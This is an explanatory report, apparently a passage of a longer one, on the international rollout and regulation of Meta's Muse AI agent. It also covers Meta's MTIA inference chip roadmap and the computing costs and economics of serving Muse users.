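|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 September | PayPal, Shopify, Expedia, Instacart (announced later in September) |
| Canada | 8 September | None known |
| Japan | 23 October | Mercari and Money Forward ME (planned) |
| Singapore | 28 October | Shopee, Lazada, Grab, ShopBack, Singapore Airlines, Agoda, Klook, Trip.com (added gradually) |
| Mexico | By 9 November | None known |
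| Australia | By 26 November | None known |
| United Kingdom | 24 November | Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Argos, Currys, ASOS, JD Sports, easyJet, Trainline |
| European Union | 7 December | None known |

It is unclear which country comes next.

### What people in Britain and the EU received

Adults in Britain can use Muse on iPhones and Android phones, on the web and inside WhatsApp. The basic version is free. Faisal noted that the launch came just before Black Friday and the Christmas shopping season. The timing suited Meta, which takes a fee on transactions Muse helps complete. According to Ingham, shopping was the most popular use in North America, although only a quarter of users there named it.

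It is less clear which EU countries have Muse. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) opens with a ski weekend in the French Alps, clothes in Milan and handmade gifts in Berlin. Levytam (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU*, found the app listed in the same three countries, France, Italy and Germany. The Hungarian report *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (iTouch.hu, 2026) adds Romania. These are four of the EU's 27 members, and an app store listing shows only that people can download the app there.

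In the same report, one of the first on the launch, iTouch.hu wrote that Meta had yet to confirm which countries it fully supported, what subscriptions would cost, or whether the WhatsApp version would work across the EU. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that Meta lists the phone apps and the website as launch platforms and describes talking to Muse in WhatsApp, but that Meta gives no prices for individual countries. The supported languages are also unconfirmed.

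GeekRadar reports that Meta's EU announcement names Muse Spark, without a version number. The announcement came eight weeks after Meta released the larger Muse Wonder models, which makes it less likely that the British reports naming Muse Spark were out of date. Meta seems to have kept the Spark family for its European launches.

Some features differ between countries. When Meta released Muse's phone calls to businesses, only paying subscribers in the United States could use them. Live voice conversations were released in November, but not in Canada. Japan Today reported that people in Japan could give Muse instructions by voice in October, two weeks before that release, but this probably meant dictating a request. Meta has promised that Muse will come to its AI glasses later in both Britain and the EU.

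### Data protection

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, began looking at agents well before Muse arrived. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) quoted Richard Nevinson of the ICO as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents in October.

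The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, described the contact with Meta in the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on launch day. Before the launch, the ICO told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The mention of the wider public is important because Muse can also process the data of people who don't use it. If someone emails a friend who has connected an inbox to Muse, the agent may read the message, although the sender never agreed to Meta's terms and may not know that Muse exists. Muse's approval requests and settings give the sender no control over how it uses that message.

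Meta also committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, through which the ICO can examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. Continuous reporting suits an agent that changes often, since a single inspection might be out of date within weeks. But Arnold did not explain what Meta has to report, how often, or what happens if it stops. He stressed that Meta remains responsible for complying with the law. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026) reported that the ICO issued advice to consumers on the same day.

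British data protection law is based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and still closely resembles it, so Meta could probably reuse much of its British preparation. This may help explain why the EU launch came only 13 days later. Under the GDPR, one national authority usually leads the supervision of a company that operates across the EU. For Meta this is normally the Irish Data Protection Commission, because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. It is unclear what the Irish regulator told Meta about Muse, or whether it asked for changes.

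According to GeekRadar, the option that lets Meta use conversations to improve its models is on by default in the standard version of the virtual machine. Users can switch it off, and Meta says doing so also excludes their earlier conversations from future development. The company also says that it does not train models on interactions that contain private messages, such as emails, and that it keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems.

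Consent under the GDPR requires an active choice, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Because the training setting is on by default, Meta probably relies on another legal ground, most likely "legitimate interests". This ground requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned and gives them a right to object. If a European regulator disagreed with Meta's assessment, Meta might have to switch the setting off by default or stop the training in Europe. People could still use the agent, but Meta would have less European data for improving it.

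### Consumer law

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, published guidance on AI agents earlier in 2026. On 30 October it joined the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom in a statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. The four regulators, which work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, listed fraud, misleading recommendations and unexpected sharing of personal data among the risks. They wrote to ministers about these agents on 16 November, eight days before Muse launched.

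On launch day, the CMA (2026) wrote that the usual consumer rules cover Muse. A company must describe its product clearly, leave out nothing important and offer fair terms. The regulator had been talking to Meta for weeks, and Radar Digital quotes the CMA as saying that Meta then changed its terms "to make them fairer for consumers". This is the clearest evidence that a British regulator altered the product's launch conditions. The extent of the changes is unclear because the CMA did not identify the clauses or publish a comparison of the old and new versions.

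Radar Digital's editors call the changes "required by the CMA" in their headline, which goes further than the quotation. The CMA described talks and a decision by Meta, and didn't mention a formal order. It also didn't formally approve Muse, and may still act if it finds problems.

The clause that makes users responsible for what Muse does is an obvious one to check. The CMA wants people to know how far a company is responsible when something goes wrong, which would matter to a user whose agent books a non-refundable room by mistake. It is unknown whether Meta softened that clause for Britain. The CMA also expects a company's terms to match how its service works in practice, which is harder if the service changes every week. A description of what Muse can do without asking might be out of date a month after a user signs up.

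Meta declined to comment when Ingham reported on its British plans on 9 November. Its known answer to the regulators is the new terms, the reporting scheme and its usual assurance that Muse asks before buying something or sending an email. Meta may have told them more in private.

In the EU, national authorities mostly enforce consumer law, although the rules on unfair terms are largely shared. It is unclear whether EU users get the terms that Meta revised for Britain. iTouch.hu reported that Muse does not currently count as a "core platform service" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes extra duties on the largest platforms. If it did, Meta could face tighter rules on combining Muse data with data from its other services. iTouch.hu also reported that discussions about Meta's wider compliance with EU law continue. It is unclear what the European Commission or national consumer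 authorities told Meta about Muse before the launch.

### Payments

An agent that pays for purchases, or that reads bank statements and gives advice, can bring a technology company under financial regulation. According to The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026), the FCA warned firms on launch day that they must work out whether their agents provide payment services, financial advice or financial promotions. Firms are not exempt just because they call themselves technology providers. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) described the FCA's warning and the statements by the ICO and CMA as coordinated.

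The FCA is unlikely to be concerned if Muse compares two phone contracts, but telling a user to move £5,000 into a particular investment, and then moving it, is much closer to what the law regulates. Neither Meta nor the FCA appears to have published a list of which Muse tasks are regulated.

Meta said in September that Muse can pay for ordinary purchases through Link, a digital wallet from Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the user's real card details. The shop needs no arrangement with Meta because it receives an ordinary card payment. Meta also planned to add Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, and support for the password manager 1Password. If Meta uses Link in Britain and the EU too, it can rely on Stripe, which already handles payments there, making this part of a launch much easier.

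In Britain and the EU, users might have to approve a purchase in Muse and then again in a banking app, which would be inconvenient for anyone hoping to delegate their weekly shopping. Rules there require banks to check the payer's identity in many online purchases with two separate proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and Muse can't provide a fingerprint. Some small and low-risk payments are exempt, and there is no public information on how often this second check interrupts Muse.

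Payment habits also differ within Europe. Dutch shoppers, for example, have long paid online mainly through iDEAL, a bank transfer system. A one-time card is of little use in shops that don't accept cards. Meta has not released a list of payment methods by EU country.

### Shops, airlines and Amazon

Muse can use almost any shop's website through its browser, so Meta doesn't strictly need local partners before it enters a country, but they make the agent more useful. According to Radar Digital, Muse can open a user's account with some partners in Britain to find a booking or repeat an order, while for others it browses the company's website.

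Koh's test in Singapore shows what can go wrong without good local connections. Muse booked a restaurant table easily but could not cancel it, because it tried to log in to a nonexistent account on Chope, a local booking platform. It also recommended a restaurant that had recently closed, because Google still listed it as open. But Muse needed no local partner to notice an overseas trip in the reporter's calendar and point out the visa rules and the digital arrival card.

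Amazon is the largest gap in Muse's availability. Koh reported that it blocks AI agents from other companies, as do the bank JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and the American rail company Amtrak. Their reasons are security and commercial conflict. The commercial conflict is easy to understand in Amazon's case, because it makes money by showing adverts to people who browse its shop, and adverts don't work on an agent. Amazon can turn an agent away even if the user has authorised it.

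Koh did not say which of Amazon's national sites apply the block, but an exception for Britain would be odd. If the block applies there, British users can still send Muse to Argos for a kettle or Currys for a laptop. The block would do more harm to price comparisons, because Muse could call a kettle the cheapest without having checked Amazon, one of the country's biggest online shops. A user who doesn't know about the block would have no reason to check.

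Other retailers are more welcoming to agents. Walmart plans to let customers create separate profiles for their agents, so that it can tell an agent's orders from a person's. Such profiles could become the usual compromise, since they give the shop some control without shutting agents out.

Muse's European partners are still unknown. GeekRadar reports that the EU launch combines global services with local ones, but cites an article in The Next Web which found that Meta's announcement does not name the local companies. The British link with easyJet may carry over, as the airline flies all over Europe, but the link with Sainsbury's, a British supermarket, is no use to shoppers in France.

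### Language and computing capacity

Britain needed little translation, whereas the EU has 24 official languages. But Meta entered Japan a month before Britain, so language does not seem to have determined the order of launches. The talks with British regulators and the approach of Black Friday are more likely reasons for Britain's later date, although Meta has not explained it.

Translating the app's buttons is easy compared with checking the agent's behaviour. Repeating the team's 100 or more pre-launch tests in all 24 languages would mean at least 2,400 tests, and some mistakes are possible only in certain languages. For instance, a German email to a landlord normally uses the formal "Sie", so a draft that used "du" could embarrass the sender even if everything else were correct. It is unclear how thoroughly Meta tested Muse in each language.

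Computing capacity may have affected the schedule more. Each new user needs another virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and about 1.2 billion people live in the markets Meta had entered by 7 December, roughly three times as many as in the United States and Canada alone.

Only a small share of those people will sign up at first, and the weekly cap on free use limits how much computing each of them can use. Still, the reported shortage of computing power in September gave Meta good reason to add countries in stages. A shortage may have caused the six-week wait before Japan, but that is a guess. It is also unclear where Meta runs the virtual machines of its British and EU users.

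### Launches compared with weekly features

Meta had no dated launches in new markets in the 45 days after 8 September. In the next 45 days, from 23 October to 7 December, it probably entered six, or one about every nine days. Meta had therefore already been entering new markets for a month when Wang mentioned new countries in late November, and the EU launch followed soon afterwards.

Preparing a launch takes much longer than nine days, as the weeks of talks with the CMA show. If each launch took six weeks to prepare, Meta would have been preparing about five at a time. Lawyers and partnership staff presumably did much of this work, so it may not have taken many engineers away from new features.

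The launches in Japan and Singapore also improve the weekly record under the loose rule, which counts announcements and links to new companies. They add two weeks to the four already found between the American and British launches, making six out of eleven. Six of the seven weeks from 20 October to 7 December brought something new in at least one country. The strict count stays at two, because a launch gives more people access to Muse without giving the agent a new ability.

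Wang's two aims may also conflict. Each new country adds rules, languages and companies that a new feature has to work with. A phone call feature, for example, has to follow laws on recording and automated calls, which vary from place to place. Meta can keep up its weekly pace by releasing such a feature in one country first, while people elsewhere wait, or it can prepare the feature for every market and release it later.

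## What are Meta's MTIA chips, and when are they due?

MTIA chips are AI processors that Meta designs for its own data centres and does not sell. The next two are code-named Arke, due in the first half of 2027, and Astrid, due at the end of that year. The content of the chip news that accompanied Wang's remark in late November is unconfirmed, but no new chip, date or quantity is known from that time. Meta published the plan in March and updated it in September, and Rijo was still describing the same four new chips on 11 October. The November coverage therefore probably repeated plans that were about two months old.

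MTIA stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Training adjusts a model's weights, and inference is running the finished model to respond to a request. Meta does much of this work on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are more general chips that it buys from Nvidia and AMD.

In 2022 Meta scrapped an in-house chip that had missed internal targets and ordered Nvidia GPUs instead, according to Rijo. Its next two generations of chips, presented in 2023 and 2024, had power limits of 25 and 90 watts and ran the models that choose posts and adverts. They used low-power memory because those models need room for very large lookup tables more than they need speed.

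Meta (2026) wrote in March that it deploys hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. xpu.pub (2026), a site about AI processors, called the deployment limited and thought it had looked like "a vanity project". Both descriptions can be fair, because Meta now plans its computing in gigawatts, and half a million chips at 90 watts each would draw 45 megawatts, less than 5 percent of one gigawatt.

### The roadmap

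Meta described four new generations of MTIA chips on 11 March in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). It planned to deploy all of them by the end of 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026). The specifications below come from Meta's table, reproduced in Zuhair's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*.

Two later reports updated the dates. In July, *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026) described an internal memo that Reuters had seen. In mid-September, Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, spoke about the next chips. The fullest account of those remarks is 杨's Chinese-language report, *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*.

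All four chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged beside the processor. The table lists its capacity in gigabytes (GB) and its bandwidth, how fast the chip can read from it, in terabytes per second (TB/s).

| Chip | Main purpose | Memory | Status | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | 216 GB, 6.1 TB/s | In production by March 2026 | Meta; Zuhair |
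| MTIA 400 (Iris) | Recommendation and generative AI | 288 GB, 9.2 TB/s | Through lab tests by March 2026; production planned from September 2026 | Meta; Paul and colleagues; Zuhair |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Generative AI inference | 288 GB, 18.4 TB/s | First samples on 1 September 2026; due in the first half of 2027 | 杨; Zuhair |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Generative AI inference | 384–512 GB, 27.6 TB/s | Design due to be finished around mid-October 2026; due at the end of 2027 | 杨; Zuhair |

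Meta's schedule has loosened a little since March, when it planned mass deployment of Arke for "early 2027". The new target is the first half of the year, which could mean as late as June. For Astrid, Meta had said only 2027, so the new target of the end of the year still fits but leaves no room for delay. It is unclear whether Meta finished Astrid's design in October, as Song expected.

Meta says it can release a new chip about every six months, while the industry usually takes one to two years. It does this partly by building each processor from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that engineers can replace one at a time. The last three chips also share the same racks and network equipment, so Meta can install a new generation without redesigning the room around it. If Arke arrives in spring and Astrid in December, the gap will be closer to nine months than six, which is still shorter than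 the industry norm.

### Iris and Arke

Two of these reports must be about different chips. Paul and colleagues wrote in July that Meta would start manufacturing a chip from September, after six weeks of testing had found no major issues. But Meta received its first 12 Arke chips from the factory on 1 September, so Arke can't be the chip it had finished testing by July.

The July chip was called Iris. According to Paul and colleagues, Meta had unveiled it in March under its technical name, so it must be one of the four chips in the table. It must be MTIA 400, because MTIA 300 was already in production in March, Arke was not available to test until September, and Astrid was still being designed. *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips*, an article on an AI news site, also identifies Iris as MTIA 400. The article would be weak evidence by itself, but the process of elimination doesn't depend on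 it.

The testing dates fit less well, because Meta wrote in March that it had finished testing MTIA 400 in its labs, but Reuters presented the end of bug-testing as news in July. The memo may have referred to tests from the previous winter, or Meta may have tested a revised version before ordering large numbers. It is also unconfirmed whether production of Iris began in September as planned.

Even if it did, Iris would not necessarily be running anything by then. Months can pass between the start of production and deployment, when racks of finished chips are working in a data centre.

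### Why memory limits an inference chip

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again, and its arithmetic units use them only briefly. Many large models are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The weights used for a token are called the active parameters.

A hypothetical model with 42 billion active parameters, each stored in one byte, reads about 42 GB from memory at each generation step. Its highest possible speed for one user is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by 42 GB.

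| Chip | Time to read 42 GB | Upper limit for one user |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 6.9 milliseconds | 145 tokens per second |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | 4.6 milliseconds | 219 tokens per second |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | 2.3 milliseconds | 438 tokens per second |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | 1.5 milliseconds | 657 tokens per second |

Real speeds would be lower, since no chip reads its memory at the full rate all the time. Faster arithmetic would hardly help. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 84 billion. Arke can perform 7 quadrillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so the arithmetic would take about 12 microseconds, compared with 2.3 milliseconds for reading from memory. With a single user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

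Between Iris and Arke, Meta doubled the memory bandwidth but raised eight-bit arithmetic by only about 17 percent, from 6 to 7 quadrillion operations a second. Rated power also rose by about 17 percent, from 1,200 to 1,400 watts, so Arke can read far more data per watt than Iris.

Storing the weights in fewer bits helps too. At half a byte per parameter, the imaginary model reads 21 GB per step and Arke's limit doubles to 876 tokens per second. The less precise numbers could make the model's answers worse, but Meta's own assessment is that its number formats preserve quality.

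#### Many users at once

A data centre handles many requests together, because serving people one by one would waste most of its money. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for everybody in the group. If 100 people share an Arke, each could in theory still receive 438 tokens per second, for a total of 43,800. The arithmetic for 100 people takes about 1.2 milliseconds, so it finishes within the 2.3 milliseconds the chip needs to read the weights. The two times are equal at around 190 people. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and each extra user slows down the rest.

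In practice the limit comes sooner, because the chip also keeps a record of each user's conversation in memory and reads it at every step. If each record takes up 1 GB, a hundred users add 100 GB to the 42 GB of weights. Each step then takes 7.7 milliseconds, so each person gets at most 130 tokens per second, and the total falls from 43,800 tokens per second to about 13,000. An agent such as Muse is likely to produce long records, since a task may involve reading dozens of emails and web pages.

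Models with experts also lose some of the benefit, because different users' tokens may need different experts. The chip then has to read more than 42 GB of weights for a group of users, and for a large group it may have to read nearly the whole model at every step.

#### Many chips at once

Splitting the model across several chips lets them read different parts of it at the same time. With eight Arkes, each would read 5.25 GB in about 0.29 milliseconds, and the limit for one user would rise to roughly 3,500 tokens per second. But the chips have to exchange partial results many times during each step. Their links within a rack carry 1.2 TB/s in each direction, about a fifteenth of the speed of Arke's memory, and each exchange adds a small delay. If the exchanges add one millisecond to each step, the limit drops to about 780 tokens per second, less than double the limit with one chip.

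Large models need several chips because all their experts must be in memory, even when most are idle. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each occupies 1,000 GB, so it needs at least four Arkes, and users' conversations need memory too. Meta connects chips in groups of 72, and 72 Arkes have about 20,700 GB of memory in total.

According to 杨, Song described the series as Meta's main chips for general inference, as distinct from chips for the market in extremely fast responses. Some chips for that market keep a model's weights in memory on the processor itself, which is much faster than HBM but holds far less. After Astrid, Meta intends to focus on speed and throughput (the amount of work a chip does in a given time). Song also expects fibre-optic connections to improve later chips.

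### Broadcom, TSMC and the first gigawatt

Meta designs its MTIA chips with Broadcom, an American chip company, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. Meta decides what the chips should be good at. Song said that Wang's division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Muse, helps by describing what its future models will need. Neither Meta nor the September reports give details of how Meta and Broadcom divide the work.

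The arrangement reduces Meta's dependence on Nvidia, but Meta still depends on one manufacturer and on memory suppliers. Paul and colleagues reported a shortage of memory chips in July and said that Meta had signed a long-term supply agreement with Samsung. It is unclear whether the agreement covers the HBM that Arke and Astrid use. An HBM shortage could delay both chips even if their design and TSMC's production went perfectly.

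Song said in September that Meta had committed to deploying more than one gigawatt of its own chips over the following 12 months. The gigawatt figure measures how much electric power the computing equipment can draw. One gigawatt would be enough for about 714,000 Arke chips at their rated 1,400 watts each, but the real number would be considerably lower because cooling, networking and the ordinary processors in each server also need power.

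The 12 months end around September 2027, before Astrid is due. Unless Astrid arrives early, Meta will have to reach the first gigawatt mainly with Iris, Arke and perhaps more MTIA 300 chips. Song expected deployment to speed up after that, as long as the AI market and demand did not collapse.

One gigawatt is a big step for a programme that began with 25-watt chips, but it is a small part of Meta's plans. The July memo set a target of 14 gigawatts of computing capacity for 2027, and AMD (2026) has agreed to supply up to six gigawatts of GPUs over several years.

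### Why Meta cancelled Olympus

Meta had also planned a chip called Olympus for both training and inference, due in 2028 or 2029. News that Meta had dropped it came out in February. Tech Brew (2026), citing The Information, wrote that the company had run into several problems developing it. Song confirmed the cancellation in September and gave cost as one of the main reasons.

Song argued that if a chip for both training and inference cost about 30 percent more, the extra expense would be completely unacceptable across several gigawatts. The same budget would buy Meta about 23 percent fewer chips. Training processes huge numbers of tokens together, so it can keep many arithmetic circuits busy, whereas an inference chip often waits for data from memory. A company that uses a training chip only to answer requests is therefore paying for circuits that may sit idle.

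However, the 30 percent figure is probably an illustration of how much a premium matters at this scale. Song used it in a conditional sentence, and Meta has not published the expected cost of Olympus or the cost of the inference chip for comparison.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives a less flattering explanation, reporting that the design was too ambitious in its packaging and in how it fitted into a larger system, and that the software was far from ready. Olympus was meant to use technology from Rivos, a chip start-up that Meta agreed to buy in 2025. Meta wanted Rivos partly for its processor core, which programmers could use in much the same way as an Nvidia GPU. Cancelling Olympus after the purchase removed one of the technical reasons for buying Rivos.

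The two explanations can both be true, since a chip that is difficult to engineer usually costs more. But Song has an obvious interest in presenting the cancellation as a sensible financial decision, and both outside accounts point to engineering trouble. Cost was probably a good reason to stop, but engineering problems may have put the project in danger first.

Without Olympus, the "training" in MTIA's name refers mostly to recommendation models. Meta says Arke and Astrid can also train generative models if necessary, but it plans to use them mainly for inference. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits a separate project, the gigawatt-scale computing cluster Prometheus, with making the Muse models possible. None of the four MTIA chips is meant mainly for training such models, so Meta almost certainly relies on other companies' GPUs for that.

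### Measured results and forecasts

The most precise recent measurement comes from MTIA 300, the chip whose work is least like running Muse. When many chips train a recommendation model together, they spend much of their time passing data to one another. On a GPU, this communication uses some of the same circuits as the training, and each slows the other down. Meta built 16 separate communication engines into MTIA 300. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) reports that large calculations lost less than 0.5 percent of their speed when communication ran at the same time. This is a good result for training recommendation models, but it is little help in predicting how cheaply a later chip will run a language model.

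Meta has fewer results to report for Arke. According to *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026), the first 12 chips performed within 2 to 3 percent of the company's simulations, and engineers immediately ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. The DeepSeek and Alibaba models are a useful test because other companies built them without Arke in mind. The close match with the simulations means TSMC produced roughly the chip that Meta and Broadcom had designed. Song saw no obvious flaw in the design but expected several more months of debugging and tuning while TSMC increased its output.

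These reports don't establish that Arke is cheaper to run than an Nvidia chip, and their accounts of Song's remarks differ. 杨 quotes Song as saying that Meta's chips are more efficient than Nvidia's current products. 信報財經新聞's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke* reports only that Meta expects the new chip to do more work per watt and per dollar. The second account is more plausible because Meta has 12 samples and no mass production, so it cannot yet know what a working data centre full of the chips will cost. Nvidia's current products may also be the wrong comparison by the time Arke arrives. AMD expected to begin shipping GPUs customised for Meta's workloads in the second half of 2026.

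Some of the published improvements also look larger than they are. Meta says that computing speed rises 25-fold from MTIA 300 to Astrid, but it compares eight-bit arithmetic on the older chip with four-bit arithmetic on the newer one. With eight-bit numbers on both, the increase is about eightfold, from 1.2 to 10 quadrillion operations a second. The 4.5-fold rise in memory bandwidth needs no such correction, and it matters more for inference. All of Astrid's figures, though, are design specifications that no one has tested on a chip.

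Arke's delivery date is easier to check against Meta's past experience. Rijo notes that, according to Meta, the 2024 chip, MTIA 200, went from first silicon to production in 16 data centre regions in less than nine months. Nine months from 1 September 2026 is 1 June 2027, which would leave Meta 30 days before the first half of the year ends. But Arke is a much more complicated chip, with a power rating more than 15 times as high.

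## Can Meta power and pay for a growing Muse, and will its own chips help?

Meta can afford to run Muse at its current size, but it can't yet afford to serve a billion people at Morgan Stanley's estimated cost per user. Arke isn't due until 2027, so it can't have supported the launches of late 2026. Meta is not known to have assigned any MTIA chip to Muse. The chips could still save Meta money, but much less than it needs to make the agent profitable.

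### Accounts, downloads and daily users

By 21 October, the number of people with a Muse account in the United States and Canada had passed 10 million, Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). About 25 percent of them, or some 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. The latest known figure is Ingham's 11 million, from 9 November, which would mean about 2.75 million people a day if the daily share held steady. No known total includes Japan, Britain or the European Union.

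Download counts differ from user counts because some people never finish setting up the agent and others use it only on the web. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that Muse passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days. Sensor Tower put seven-day retention, roughly the share of new users still coming back after a week, at 30 percent. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal data from the first weeks, reported that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

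Growth has slowed. In *用户增速骤降62%，摩根士丹利测算Muse每用户月成本最高130美元*, 董 cites the data firm TickerTrends, which found that Muse was adding about 74,000 daily users a day in early October, down from 198,000 in mid-September. The organisation that publicised those figures had disclosed a short position, so it stood to gain from a falling share price. But the account totals also suggest a slowdown. Muse gained an average of more than 230,000 accounts a day up to 21 October and about 50,000 a day over the next 19 days, although rounding makes the second figure very rough. Meta was also promoting Muse more heavily by then. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse's share of Meta's advertising spending rose from 23 percent in September to 39 percent in the first weeks of October.

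### The faults in September

Muse had only about 700,000 daily users when its service faltered in late September. 李 reported in *还没破百万日活，Meta Muse就频频掉链子* that the monitoring site SaaSHub listed it as "degraded". People could still reach Muse but kept reporting problems, most often that it couldn't search. In a separate stress test, a researcher asked Muse to create 120 subagents, helpers that each take on part of a job, and it created 33.

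财联社's *爆火的Meta Muse，出现算力不足导致的故障* (2026) blamed Muse's faults on a lack of computing power. Meta does not appear to have confirmed this or given another cause. Wang came nearest to an explanation on 9 September, before these reports, when he said that early users were consuming about ten times as much as the company's internal testers. According to 李, Meta then raised its usage allowances, which would be an odd response to a severe shortage. 财联社's wording is less clear and could mean that Meta added restrictions.

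李 also cautioned that the faults didn't prove a shortage. Meta may limit how many subagents one person can run, and a search fault can be an ordinary bug. By 13 November, Outage.Report's *Is Muse down?* (2026) had recorded no Muse outage, only scattered complaints, including one from a paying subscriber who had been unable to get in since 16 October. This is weak evidence of good service, because a site that relies on public complaints can easily miss faults that affect only some tasks.

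### Why an agent needs so much computing power

A chatbot can often answer a question with a single call to its model, but an agent calls the model again after each step, and each call includes the record of what has happened so far. Suppose Muse begins a hotel booking with 5,000 tokens of instructions and background, and each of 30 steps adds 2,000 tokens of web pages and results. The first call covers 5,000 tokens and the last covers 63,000. The task uses about a million tokens in total, whereas a chatbot might use 2,000 to answer a question about the same hotel. Software can store and reuse much of the work on earlier text, which reduces the computing needed for repeated tokens but doesn't eliminate it.

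Muse also calls the model when nobody is talking to it. If its heartbeat ran every half hour and used 10,000 tokens each time, Muse would use about 3.4 million tokens a week on top of its user's requests. The real interval and token count aren't public.

Each user also has a virtual machine with two virtual processors, 8 GB of memory and 100 GB of storage. Roach (2026), in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts*, identified the underlying hardware as AMD server processors with 128 cores each. These ordinary processors run the browser and the agent's programs, while the model itself needs GPUs or similar chips.

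李 cites a calculation that 100 million users would need about 1.58 million such processors if nobody shared. The actual need would be far lower, because most people's machines are idle at any given moment. Morgan Stanley, whose analysis 董 summarises, assumes that a billion daily users would need 300 million machines running at once, including a margin for busy periods. The bank estimates that the processors Meta is acquiring in 2026 could run 321 million. Meta needs many of those processors for Facebook, Instagram and its other work, but a shortage of them is unlikely to limit Muse soon. Meta rents some of that capacity from Amazon, which blocks Meta's agent from its shop.

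GPUs are a much tighter limit. Using Morgan Stanley's assumptions, 董 calculates that a billion daily users would need about 38 gigawatts of Nvidia GPUs if each used a quarter of the free allowance. Meta's target for all its computing in 2027 is 14 gigawatts. On the same assumptions, November's 2.75 million daily users would need only about 0.1 gigawatts. If Muse did run short in September, it was probably because Meta had set aside too little hardware for it rather than because the company owned too little.

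### What one user costs

Meta has not published the cost of serving one user. When an analyst asked on the October call, chief financial officer Susan Li said she had no figure to share, according to 字母AI's *Muse刚火，小扎就催它挣钱了* (2026). Morgan Stanley estimates the cost at $3 to $130 a month, with a central case of $37.

The central case assumes that someone uses a quarter of the free weekly allowance of 100 million tokens, in 20 sessions a day. That is about 108 million tokens a month, which cost about $24 at 22.5 cents per million. Each session uses the virtual machine for ten minutes, so monthly use is roughly 100 hours. At 12 cents an hour, this adds $12, and storage adds 60 cents.

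Brian Nowak, the bank's analyst, thinks $37 is close to the upper limit, because the calculation uses Amazon's list price for renting virtual machines and Meta would pay less. Twenty sessions a day also seems like a lot for an ordinary user. If users consume 5 percent of the free allowance, the cost falls to $124 a year, or about $10.30 a month.

Zuckerberg told investors that he expected to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Much of this gain would have to come from the models. Meta plans to distil its largest models, which means training small ones to reproduce much of what the large ones can do. One chip can serve more people with a smaller model. *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a November release that fits this plan, though it is unclear whether the Muse agent uses Muse Ember.

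### Fees, subscriptions and a large free allowance

Zuckerberg wants Muse to be free for most people. Reece quoted him at Connect as saying that Meta expected to profit over time from "a small fee from transactions". He later told investors that businesses, not shoppers, would probably pay it. People who want more tokens or the most advanced models can subscribe, and companies will be able to pay for extra features.

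Meta has not announced a fee rate. Nowak described the initial rates as tiny and doesn't expect substantial revenue until late 2027 or 2028.

If the fee is 1 percent, Meta would earn about $2 per purchase, based on Zuckerberg's figure of over $200 for the average purchase, which includes travel. The table shows how many purchases a month would cover the cost of computing, assuming that every purchase is exactly $200 and that Meta keeps the whole fee. The last column also assumes that a quarter of users shop, which is close to the share Meta reported, and that the fees on their purchases must also cover the computing costs of users who don't shop.

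| Assumed monthly cost per user | Basis | Purchases needed if everyone shops | Purchases needed per shopper if one in four shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37 | Morgan Stanley's central case | 19 | 74 |
| $10.30 | 5 percent of the free allowance | 6 | 21 |
| $3.70 | Central case after a tenfold improvement | 2 | 8 |

Few people will spend $14,800 a month on 74 purchases through an agent, and even eight purchases would come to $1,600. A 3 percent fee would cut these numbers to about a third, but a shop that already pays for card processing and delivery may not accept it. Meta also has little bargaining power with companies that can refuse Muse, as Amazon does.

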